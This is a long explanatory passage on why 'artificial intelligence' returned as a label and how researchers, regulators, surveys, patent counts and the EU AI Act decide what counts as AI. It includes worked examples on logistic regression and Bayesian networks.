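Cardon and colleagues call the return of the term "artificial intelligence" an enigma. The computer industry usually gives old ideas new names to make them sound exciting. Here it gave a successful technology an old name associated with past failures, which neural network researchers had avoided for decades. The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan has pointed out the irony that Norbert Wiener's programme now dominates "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology", which McCarthy had chosen partly to get away from Wiener.

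In his last column on the subject for Communications of the ACM, Haigh looks outside universities to explain the use of the AI label. "Machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical and unfamiliar, while people know artificial intelligence from films, novels and video games. A company seeking attention from investors and the public therefore has a reason to prefer the familiar phrase.

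This explains why people chose "AI" over other names, but not when. The murderous computer HAL was already famous in 1968 and *The Terminator* came out in 1984, yet companies and researchers avoided the term in the 1990s. By 2015, neural networks were winning contests and making money, so the memory of earlier failures no longer put anyone off.

The name may also have come back because it fitted the work again. The Dartmouth proposal had aimed at many abilities, and by the 2010s one family of methods was making progress on speech, translation, images and the game of Go. Haigh himself reports that these techniques, unlike most of what traditional AI had produced, were both practical and general. In 2009, for example, Hinton and two students at Microsoft needed only months to match a speech transcription system the company had been developing for more than a decade.

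The timing counts against the strong version of this explanation, that achievements alone brought the AI name back. The name had already returned by 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. At that point, Cardon and colleagues judged deep learning "very far from satisfying the needs of the general artificial intelligence program". A network that labels photographs is a better pattern recogniser, and the organisers in London had turned pattern recognition away in 1971. "Machine learning" would have been an accurate name for such systems, and people could have kept it.

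A weaker version of the argument, based on aims instead of achievements, is more plausible. Some of the people who founded and funded the new companies openly wanted to build a general intelligence. Haigh describes their talk of AGI as a revival of the field's early dream, and says that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, popularised it. For these founders and funders, "artificial intelligence" described the goal, as it had for McCarthy. Haigh would probably call this part of the brand. On a web page about his book project, *AI History Project*, he writes that there has been "very little technical continuity" in what people have called AI since the 1950s, and that what has continued is a promise of imminent revolution. But a shared aim is also a kind of continuity, and it would be odd to call it mere marketing when the people who held it spent years on work that hardly anyone would publish.

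Popular culture better explains why journalists, customers and investors took up the term "AI", while the field's old aim better explains why some researchers wanted it back. The case for the name has grown stronger since it returned, because today's language models are much closer to what the Dartmouth proposal described than any system that won a contest in 2012.

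## How did older statistical methods come to be called AI?

When the AI label came back in the 2010s, people applied it to more than neural networks. They also began to use it for methods that astronomers, botanists and telephone engineers had worked with for decades. An introductory course in machine learning or AI today is likely to include most of these six:

| Method | What it does | Who introduced it | Early use |
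|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Finds the line or curve with the smallest total of squared errors | Adrien-Marie Legendre, 1805 | Orbits of comets |
| Principal components | Replaces many related measurements with a few combinations that keep most of the variation | Karl Pearson, 1901 | Fitting lines and planes to points, later scores on psychological tests |
| Markov chains | Predict the next item in a sequence from the current one | Andrey Markov, 1906 | Probability theory |
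| Discriminant analysis | Finds the weighted sum of measurements that best separates known groups | Ronald Fisher, 1936 | Telling species of iris apart |
| Logistic regression | Turns a weighted sum into a probability | Joseph Berkson, 1944, with a curve that Pierre-François Verhulst had used for population growth in 1838 | Effects of different doses of a drug or poison |
| k-means | Sorts points into *k* groups around their averages | Hugo Steinhaus, 1956, and Stuart Lloyd, 1957 | Coding telephone signals |

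Only k-means is younger than the Dartmouth proposal, and none of these people was trying to build a thinking machine. Markov's work comes closest to a modern language model. In 1913 he counted how often vowels and consonants followed each other in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. About 13% of vowels and about 66% of consonants were followed by a vowel. A language model also predicts what comes next from what came before, but Markov looked back only one letter, and he wanted to settle a point about the laws of probability.

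### One formula, two names

The credit score from the earlier list of hard cases shows why the label is so easy to move. Suppose a bank knows two things about a borrower, who has spent 2 years in the same job and has missed 1 payment. The bank's formula gives each year a weight of 0.5 and each missed payment a weight of −1.2, and then adds a constant of 0.1:

$$z = 0.5 \times 2 + (-1.2) \times 1 + 0.1 = -0.1$$

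The logistic function turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.1}} \approx 0.475$$

The borrower therefore has an estimated 47.5% chance of repaying the loan.

A statistician would call this a logistic regression with two predictors. A neural network researcher would call it a network with one unit. It is the simple perceptron with a smooth curve in place of the threshold. Both descriptions are correct, and the two specialists could translate each other's terms:

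| In statistics | In neural network research | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | Inputs or features | 2 and 1 |
| Coefficients | Weights | 0.5 and −1.2 |
| Intercept | Bias | 0.1 |
| Logistic function | Sigmoid activation | Turns −0.1 into 0.475 |
| Fitting | Training or learning | Choosing the three numbers from past loans |

The difference in the last row is only one of procedure. Suppose this borrower did repay, so the right answer was 1 and the formula's result was too low by 0.525. To train the network, a researcher multiplies this error by each input and by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds the results to the weights. The weight for years in the job rises from 0.5 to 0.605, the weight for missed payments from −1.2 to about −1.148, and the constant from 0.1 to about 0.153. For the same borrower, the formula now gives about 0.554, which is closer to 1. A statistician would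 normally use a faster procedure on all the past loans at once. Given the same data, both specialists should end up with the same weights, because they are minimising the same measure of error and it has a single lowest point.

The arithmetic therefore doesn't determine whether the credit score is AI. As with A\* and Dijkstra's algorithm, the label has to be explained by who used the method and what they wanted from it.

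### AI researchers take up probability

AI researchers took the first steps in bringing AI and statistics closer together. Early AI programs reasoned with statements that were either true or false. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but they calculated it from arbitrarily assigned rules, as Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM.

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had made his name in heuristic search, began to develop a better method, the *Bayesian network*, in the 1980s. It is a diagram of things that may be true, with arrows showing which directly influence which. It also gives the probability of each thing for every combination of its direct influences. Suppose a car fails to start whenever its battery is dead or its tank is empty, and each has an independent 10% chance of being true. The chance that the car starts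 is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so it fails 19% of the time. If it has just failed, the chance of a dead battery is 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53%. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, that fully explains the failure, and the chance of a dead battery drops back to 10%.

A rule such as "if the car does not start, suspect the battery" makes it hard to revise that suspicion in the last step, because nothing about the battery has changed. In a Bayesian network, the revision follows from the laws of probability.

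Pearl published *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* in 1988. Stuart Russell has compared Pearl's contribution to what George Boole did for logic. He says that within a few years, leading researchers from both the logical and the neural network camps had adopted the probabilistic approach, often simply called "modern". Russell and Norvig called their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It gave special attention to probabilistic methods and devoted one of its 27 chapters to neural networks. Its emphasis on rational agents also brought in ideas from economics and operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, which earlier AI textbooks had left out.

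Russell helped to define this change, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance. But research on language changed in the same way. IBM's researchers did not regard their speech recogniser as AI. It used a hidden Markov model, an extension of Markov's chains. According to Haigh, such statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in mainstream research on analysing sentences by about 1992.

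Pearl's networks and IBM's models both use probability, but in different ways. In Pearl's networks, human experts define how the parts of a problem are related, and the program can justify its conclusion by showing those relationships. The numbers in IBM's models came from counting words in a huge amount of text and don't correspond to any particular piece of knowledge. Most of today's AI descends from work like IBM's, which Pearl has criticised as "just fitting a curve to data".

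### Statisticians leave prediction to others

Statisticians could have claimed this kind of curve fitting as their own, but Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, thought they had left it to others. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures of data analysis. Both picture nature as a black box that turns inputs into an output.

In the first culture, statisticians assume they know roughly what is in the box. They pick a model, such as a linear or logistic regression, estimate its numbers from the data, check that it fits, and use it to explain how nature works. In the second, researchers treat the contents of the box as unknown. They look for any procedure that predicts the output well for new cases, such as a neural network or a *decision tree*, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Breiman estimated that 98%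 of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, which also included many people in other fields.

One of Breiman's own projects shows the difference. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to tell whether a chemical compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum alone, a record of the weights of its fragments. Breiman had 30,000 compounds whose structure was known, and set aside 5,000 of them for testing. Discriminant analysis was hard to adapt to spectra of different lengths, so he turned to a decision tree that could choose from 1,500 questions. It was right about 95% of the time, for compounds with and without chlorine. When he described the method to a friend in the Berkeley statistics department, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

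Breiman writes that in the mid-1980s a new community took up neural networks and decision trees for problems such as recognising speech and handwriting. Its members were young computer scientists, physicists and engineers, "plus a few aging statisticians". The statistician Robert Kass similarly recalls in *The Two Cultures* (2021) that the computer scientists largely ignored traditional statistics and often succeeded anyway.

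In Breiman's comparison, a single decision tree misclassified 12.4% of a set of letters, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many slightly different trees, misclassified 3.4%. But nobody could easily explain why the forest classified a letter as it did. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for being easy to interpret and forests an F.

Breiman classed logistic regression as a statisticians' method, but either culture can use the formula. A medical researcher may fit a logistic regression to learn how strongly smoking affects the risk of a disease, and will care mostly about the weights. A bank that fits one to decide who gets a loan will care mostly about how often its predictions are right. This difference in purpose explains the change of name better than anything in the mathematics, because a regression starts to look like machine learning when people judge it by its predictions.

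By that standard, Breiman himself was doing machine learning in the 1970s, when he used large linear regressions on more than 450 weather variables to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. A company that did the same thing today would probably advertise it as AI. He used five years of data to fit the regressions and two more to test them, but the project failed because it gave too many false alarms.

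### From statistics to machine learning to AI

People usually relabel older statistical methods as AI in two steps. Least squares, for example, counts as machine learning because it fits a formula to data, and people treat machine learning as part of AI. The introduction to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) describes machine learning as a "subset of AI". By this reasoning, Legendre seems to have been doing AI when he published the method of least squares in 1805.

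The second step was not true for much of the field's history, when many people who worked on learning and pattern recognition kept away from AI. The two steps also use "part of" in different ways. Machine learning is a research field within AI, but least squares is part of machine learning only as a tool that researchers use, often as a simple baseline for a new method to beat. That use does not make least squares a kind of AI, just as chemists' use of long division does not make it a kind of chemistry.

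The line between statistical methods and AI is still hard to draw. Logistic regression is equivalent to a neural network with one sigmoid unit, so anyone who excludes it from AI must exclude that network too, and then decide how many units are enough. This makes it difficult for legislators to regulate AI without also regulating ordinary spreadsheets. The most defensible place to draw the line is probably at the first hidden layer, because a program with a hidden layer learns some of its own input features.

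### "Applied statistics"

Asked for a different name for AI in a 2023 interview with Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*, Ted Chiang immediately answered "applied statistics" (quoted by Gruber, 2023, on the blog Daring Fireball). He recalled a Twitter exchange in which someone asked what artificial intelligence was and someone else replied, "A poor choice of words in 1954". Chiang agreed that the name was a poor choice and thought a different phrase might have prevented much of today's confusion.

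Chiang objected mainly to words such as "learn", "understand" and "know", and to chatbots that call themselves "I", because he thought such language leads people to see signs of a mind where there is none. The credit score example gives him some support, since nobody thinks a bank's regression has a mind when a statistician "fits" it, but the same procedure sounds more impressive when a network "learns". He was still impressed by the results. In a passage that the blogger Chuck Grimmett reproduces, he calls it "genuinely amazing" that they can come out of a statistical analysis of text.

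Haigh agrees that "AI" has always been a vague term for marketing particular technologies, and that most current systems model the statistical properties of their training data. But he objects that symbolic AI owed nothing to statistics. The Logic Theorist and XCON support his objection, since both followed rules that people had written and neither estimated anything from a sample. "Applied statistics" would have been a wrong description of the field's best-known work for about thirty years.

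A different objection concerns the systems Chiang was talking about. In a logistic regression, people choose the inputs. If they choose badly, no weights will help, as with the "exclusive or" function, which a single unit can't compute from its two inputs. If somebody adds a third input that is 1 only when both of the others are 1, a single unit can compute the function, with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5. A network with a hidden layer can find a useful extra input like this by itself during training. Researchers call what the hidden layers compute *learned representations*.

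A large language model does this on a much larger scale. Its last step is close to a logistic regression, extended from two possible outcomes to tens of thousands, one for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The inputs to this step come from many earlier layers instead of being chosen by a person. The credit score has three adjustable numbers, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion. Developers now also train such models by trial and error, rewarding answers that pass a check, which goes beyond analysing existing text.

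None of this refutes Chiang's phrase, since training still consists of adjusting numbers to reduce an average error or raise an average reward. But the phrase describes how people make the system and reveals very little about what it can do afterwards, much as "applied physics" accurately describes both a kettle and a jet engine. Gruber went further than Chiang and wrote that language models create a powerful illusion of "low-level intelligence". That was more natural to say in June 2023 than it is now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Whether "mere statistics" could be dangerous also depends on what the systems can do, so we can't judge it from the name.

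### Selling statistics as AI

Chiang said nobody adopts his term because "it's not as sexy". Emmert-Streib and colleagues similarly complain that AI comes with slogans, like any commercial product. They suspect that AI seems more mysterious than statistics partly because its vague definition leaves much room for wishful thinking.

Borrowed terms had made ordinary mathematics sound more exciting before. In the 1990s, researchers promoted *genetic algorithms*, which combine the "genes" of successful solutions to breed better ones. Haigh describes the method as essentially a form of hill climbing with biological terms added. Hill climbing is an established technique that improves a solution step by step.

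*AI washing* means claiming that a product uses AI when it does not, or hardly does. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first settlements over such claims, with two investment advisers. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely told clients and the public that it used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

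Later cases involved people doing the work that AI was supposed to do. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-taking, but most orders had needed human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. According to the indictment, he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

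The authorities did not need to define AI in any of these cases, because what each company said about its product was far from what the product did under any definition. A lender who advertises "AI-powered decisions" and runs a logistic regression is in a much safer position. The advertisement may mislead customers who imagine something like a chatbot, but the lender can point to many textbooks that teach logistic regression as machine learning. As people use the term more loosely, it becomes harder to make a false claim with it, and customers learn less from hearing it.

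Medical devices allow a more precise check, because companies must describe them to a regulator before selling them. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, compares those descriptions with the companies' advertising, which can reveal whether a company mentions AI only in its advertising. The description and the advertising both mention AI for MammoScreen, software that looks for signs of breast cancer, and neither does for NightOwl, a wearable sleep monitor.

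### Devices that became AI afterwards

The FDA first published its list of AI devices in 2021, so it applied the label to older products retroactively. The oldest are AutoPap and PAPNET, two machines from 1995 that helped laboratories check cervical smears for cancer. PAPNET's generic name in its approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, doesn't mention AI. The label is fair, though, because PAPNET used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells for a person to examine.

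The list has also gained old products. The October 2023 version contains 13 devices that the FDA authorised before 2012, and the early 2026 version, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 21. The eight additions include AutoPap and two 1998 products, ImageChecker (for reading mammograms) and Logicon (for finding tooth decay). AutoPap was probably added late. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of all the devices on the list up to August 2024, begins on November 8, 1995, when PAPNET was approved. AutoPap had been approved about six weeks earlier.

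The FDA may not have changed its mind about what AI is. In 2023 it reported that better search methods had found 16 devices from earlier periods. Seven of the eight later additions have file numbers for premarket approvals, the strictest kind of authorisation, and the 2023 version contains few of these. The simplest explanation is that the agency searched a set of files it had mostly missed before.

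The FDA finds devices for its AI list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summary of each authorisation, or by the device's class. ImageChecker and Logicon have the same product code as Videa Dental AI, which the FDA authorised in September 2025. An old device may therefore be on the list because newer ones that do the same job use AI.

Searching summaries for AI terms can miss devices that use AI. The FDA acknowledged in 2023 that companies write most of the summaries themselves, include what they consider important, and may leave out their AI methods. If two devices use the same statistical classifier, only one might be counted as AI because the other company's summary left out the term.

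Researchers outside the agency had the same trouble. *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*, published in 2020, examined 64 devices that various sources described as AI, but only 29 met its criteria based on the FDA's own announcements. Even among those 29, the announcement for EnsoSleep, which helps diagnose sleep disorders, mentioned only an "automated algorithm".

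By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Much of this growth is surely real, because companies have put deep learning into many scanners. But the FDA now encourages companies to include information in their summaries that helps it identify AI devices, so the count could rise even if the devices stayed the same.

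## What do researchers, officials and the public count as AI?

The FDA's count of AI devices depends partly on how companies word their summaries. Statisticians who count AI research, AI patents or firms that use AI have much the same problem. So do pollsters, because respondents have to decide what counts as AI before they answer a question about it.

### Research and reference books

Latanya Sweeney compared AI research with the definitions of AI in ten reference works, some on computing and some general. Only 27 of the 996 AI works she examined modelled human thinking or behaviour, but nine of the ten reference works defined AI by comparison with human thinking or behaviour. She concluded that outsiders expect something that hardly any AI researchers work on.

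Much of this contrast comes from Sweeney's sorting rules. She counted a work as human-like only if its program used a model of how people do the same task, as the General Problem Solver did, or imitated how they behave, as ELIZA did. She counted it as ideal if its program aimed at correct answers or the best action. Few programmers aim at anything else, so the ideal class was bound to be very large. All the works also came from one textbook, whose authors prefer to define AI as rational action. To check whether this skewed the result, Sweeney also sorted the references in Patrick Winston's 1992 textbook. Some classes changed by 10 to 20%, but the overall result held.

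Experts writing at nearly the same time chose mostly different work to represent their field. Winston cited 533 works, and Russell and Norvig's book, which came out three years later, cites only 110 of them.

The evidence about outsiders is weaker because ten reference works are a very small sample and the people who write entries on AI are not the public.

### Researchers, city employees and policy documents

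In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues asked 98 AI researchers which of six technologies they considered AI, without offering a definition. They recruited the researchers mainly through mailing lists.

| Technology | Researchers who agreed at least somewhat that it is AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence-plate readers | 80% |
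| Software that compares faces with police booking photographs | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared cameras | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

The researchers disagreed sharply only about whether the vacuum cleaner counted as AI. Researchers can apparently agree on most cases without agreeing on a definition.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, found that city government employees did not always recognise that the surveillance technologies they had to regulate relied on algorithms or machine learning. The later paper gives licence-plate readers and booking-photo software as examples, which it attributes to earlier work in Seattle.

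This looks like the AI effect, since Lighthill's 1973 list of AI research included reading printed characters, but nobody has shown that these employees ever called a plate reader AI and then stopped. They may have known it by the job it does. Either way, a city that orders its departments to report their AI systems could get a list that omits plate readers, although four out of five researchers would have included them. One city's experience doesn't show how common the problem is.

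Krafft and colleagues also compared definitions. Of the 18 researchers who wrote one, 13 described ideal reasoning or behaviour rather than human-like behaviour. That is a small group, and the two people who sorted the definitions at first agreed on only 56% of them. In a second survey, 65% of 86 researchers preferred a definition of the ideal kind when given four examples. By contrast, 57% of the definitions in 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019 compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Their publishers included companies and campaigning organisations as well as governments, so the study is only indirect evidence of what lawmakers think.

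Krafft and colleagues worry that policymakers who define AI by comparison with people will focus on future machines and neglect harmful systems already in use. Among the researchers they surveyed in 2019, 83% thought discrimination, a present harm, was a relevant issue for AI research, and 42% thought the same of threats to humanity's existence.

The worry that human-like definitions turn attention to the future depends on how those definitions are read. One of the paper's examples, from the Alan Turing Institute in London, describes AI as making computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. Deep Blue and a licence-plate reader both fit this description, though neither works as a person does. The definition mentions people only to identify the tasks, so it needn't turn anyone's attention to the future. Some of the definitions in Sweeney's nine reference works may mention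 people only for the same purpose. Also, Krafft and colleagues could treat human-like AI as hypothetical in 2019, but a chatbot now fits most human-like definitions better than a licence-plate reader does.

### What the public has in mind

Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed the British public for a 2019 paper. Of the 622 people who described AI, 261 mentioned computers that do things such as learning, thinking or making decisions, and 155 described AI as robots.

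Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots came first with 29%. Robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*, came second with 8%, ahead of images and videos (7%) and generative AI or language models (6%). Chatbots have probably displaced robots in many people's minds, but these two surveys can't prove it, because they took place in different countries and one asked people to describe AI while the other asked for the first technology they thought of. Most Americans also don't share one picture of AI, since even the most common answer came from fewer than a third of respondents.

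Many people use the word more broadly than their first association suggests. Pew found that 66% of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a week, yet 51% don't use chatbots. At least 17% of adults must therefore be counting something else, perhaps voice assistants or the summaries that search engines now display.

People can also use the term "AI" more narrowly than a pollster does. In *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, Maese describes a Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 adults in late 2024. Only 36% said they had used an AI product in the past week. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product it considered AI-enabled (virtual assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shops), and 99% had used at least one. Maese concludes that nearly two thirds of Americans use AI without realising it.

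Some respondents surely didn't know that a program chooses what they see on social media. But Gallup's conclusion depends on its own broad list of what counts as AI being correct. Weather forecasts in 2024, for example, still came mainly from physical simulations of the atmosphere. Someone who checked the forecast and then denied using AI may have had a narrower idea of AI than Gallup, and not necessarily a worse one. The survey clearly shows how far apart the two ideas are, but it can't show who is mistaken.

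The public's descriptions vary just as much. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors Americans use for AI, found no dominant image. Brains accounted for 10%, robots 8%, libraries 5% and teachers 3%. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Americans who knew more about AI tended to describe it with words such as "artificial" and "fast", while those who knew less preferred "smart" and "intelligent". This would fit Turing's remark that understanding a machine removes the temptation to see intelligence in it. But older people also preferred "artificial", so knowledge may not be the whole reason.

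This makes it risky to compare polls about AI over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a two-wave survey that found people had become less willing to accept AI, and adds that their idea of what AI is may also have changed. Someone could accept "AI" in 2021 while thinking of a navigation app and reject it in 2025 while thinking of a chatbot, without having changed their mind about either.

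### One system under several names

Measuring the effect of the word itself requires keeping everything else the same. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) did this in two experiments with mostly British participants, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*

In the first study, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms and rated what it referred to on scales from 1 to 5. "Artificial intelligence" scored 2.39 for human-like qualities such as having intentions, compared with 1.76 for "computer program". For competence it scored 4.01, above "sophisticated statistical model" at 3.44 but below "computer" at 4.23. The term made no significant difference when participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, ranging from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that when participants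 compare a system directly with a person, they may take every term to mean simply "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, something assigned Chris a machine part to check. In the other, it evaluated his work from recordings of his calls with customers. The researchers changed only the name of the thing that made the decision. These are the average levels of trust, from 1 to 7:

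| Who or what decides | Evaluating Chris's work | Assigning Chris a task |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When a machine evaluated Chris, people trusted it least if it was called "artificial intelligence" and most if it was called a "statistical model". Fairness ratings followed a similar pattern, at 3.00 for AI and 4.05 for the statistical model. So Ted Chiang's term "applied statistics" might well have made people more comfortable with being judged by a machine. But for assigning a task, the statistical model came last. Trust in a term therefore depends on the use, and a company would need to know how its system will be used before choosing the name people trust most.

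Each person saw a randomly assigned term, so the differences between the groups are good evidence that the wording affects judgements. However, there were only 40 to 48 people for each combination of term and task, and the wording had no detectable effect on answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT was released, so people may understand "artificial intelligence" quite differently today.

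Langer and colleagues also warn that wording can make studies contradict each other. They repeated part of an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" that assigned tasks. They got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but not when they used the other terms, including Lee's own, "algorithm". Wording can't explain why the two studies disagree on "algorithm", so the cause must be some other difference between them, or chance.

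### How many businesses use AI?

From September 2023, the US Census Bureau regularly asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), this wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the bureau began to ask about AI "in any business function" instead. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share of firms saying they used AI rose from 10% in September, before the change, to 17.3% in November.

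The new question picked up uses of AI that the old one had missed, so the rise over two months does not mean that American firms adopted AI that fast. The effect varied by industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the rate rose by 159% among manufacturers but by only 47% in professional services. A factory that used a chatbot only for its advertising could truthfully have answered no to the old question, but a law firm that used one to draft text would already have counted, because drafting is part of the service it sells.

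The old wording had also made American firms look slower to adopt AI than European ones, although American workers use AI more than European workers do. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this discrepancy to differences in the survey questions. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates surveys that ask firms whether they use any of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, for any purpose. In European countries, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it for production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed used this relationship to project that about 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025.

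The new American question produced only half that figure. The economists think the list may explain much of the remaining gap. A manager whose firm uses speech recognition will say yes when it appears on a list, but may not think of it when asked about "AI", just as Gallup's respondents forgot their navigation apps or didn't count them. The European ratio may also not apply to the United States, which would make 34% a poor estimate.

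Other American surveys give much higher numbers. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work, and executives' answers to the Survey of Business Uncertainty implied that 78% of workers were employed by firms that use AI. Allen attributes the differences mainly to what each survey counts. If nine shops with five employees each don't use AI and one company with 155 employees does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 77.5% of the workers are employed by a firm that uses it. American employment is also concentrated in large firms, though less sharply. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers.

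Weighting by employees only partly explains the 78%, though. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census Bureau's own survey this way in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the rate rose from 18% to only 32%, leaving 46 percentage points to explain. Allen mentions some possible reasons: executives may know more about their firm's AI than whoever fills in the Census form, they may feel pressure to report that they use it, and firms answering the Census Bureau may still assume that only substantial uses count.

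| What the survey counted | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 23% |
| The same survey's rate for any business function, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
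| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers employed by firms that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |

The 23% is odd because 18% of firms in the same Census survey said they used AI in a business function. Some firms evidently don't count an employee asking a chatbot to write something as the business using AI. The Census figures also have ordinary survey weaknesses. Late in 2025, about 20,000 of the 200,000 firms surveyed in each round replied, and about a tenth of those didn't know whether they used AI.

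### Counting patents

Patents look easier to count, because the documents are public and nobody has to answer a question. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, tried four ways of finding AI patents among those granted in the United States from 1990 to 2019:

| Method | AI patents found |
|---|---|
| Search the text for AI-related keywords | 67,187 |
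| Combine keywords with patent classes, as the World Intellectual Property Organization does | 158,652 |
| Find patents that cite AI research | 178,004 |
| Use the US Patent and Trademark Office's machine-learning method | 595,047 |

The largest count is almost nine times the smallest. Together the methods found 735,565 patents, but all four found only 1.36% of them, or about 10,000. That percentage slightly overstates the disagreement, because the keyword search found so few patents that the overlap could not have exceeded 9%. Still, only about 15% of the patents found by the keyword search were also found by all three other methods.

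The methods also show different trends. In the last years of the period, growth sped up according to the keyword and World Intellectual Property Organization methods, but slowed down according to the citation and Patent Office methods. Hötte and colleagues suspect that the keywords did well because people had chosen terms related to deep learning, which was booming. A list like that would miss a new approach until somebody added its name. Hötte and colleagues decline to say which method is right, since there is no agreed definition to check them against, and recommend that governments use several.

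## How do laws decide what counts as AI?

A law has to settle whether each system counts as AI, because companies need to know whether they must comply. A statistical office, by contrast, can publish four counts of AI patents and let readers choose. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, shows how hard it is to write a legal definition. Its drafters began with a list of techniques, then replaced it with a general definition that the European Commission had to explain in a separate 12-page document.

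### From a list to a definition

The Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft in April 2021. It defined an AI system as software that pursues objectives set by people, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and uses at least one technique from an annex. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- approaches based on logic and knowledge, including expert systems
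- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods"

The statistical group covered the bank's credit score and arguably any spreadsheet that draws a trend line through last year's sales. Dijkstra's algorithm and A\* also qualified, since both are search methods. The list would have become outdated, as every list of techniques does, so the draft allowed the Commission to update it.

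The final Act has no such annex. Its definition closely follows one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD described an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. A thermostat fits this quite well, since it decides when to heat a room to a temperature that somebody has set. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023. The new version allows objectives to be implicit and adds "content" to the list of outputs, which covers what chatbots and image generators produce. It also requires an AI system to *infer* how to generate its outputs.

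The US Congress borrowed the 2019 version for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but added three steps: an AI system perceives an environment, turns what it perceives into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to work out options. This addition probably excludes thermostats, which build no model. An American defence law of 2018 has five definitions, and a system needs to meet only one. They include systems designed to "think or act like a human" and systems designed to "act rationally", which cover most of Russell and Norvig's grid. Both American laws mainly organise government research, so a loose definition does little damage. The EU's definition has greater consequences because the EU can fine companies.

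### Seven elements and three systems

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) came out in February 2025, and the Commission formally adopted them that July. They divide the Act's definition, Article 3(1), into seven elements:

1. The system runs on a machine. Even a biological computer would qualify.
2. It has some autonomy. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail here. A program that waits for someone to type in the data still passes if it then produces the output by itself.
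3. It *may* adapt after deployment. Because of the word "may", a system that never adapts can qualify too.
4. It has objectives, which its developers stated or which one can deduce from its behaviour.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
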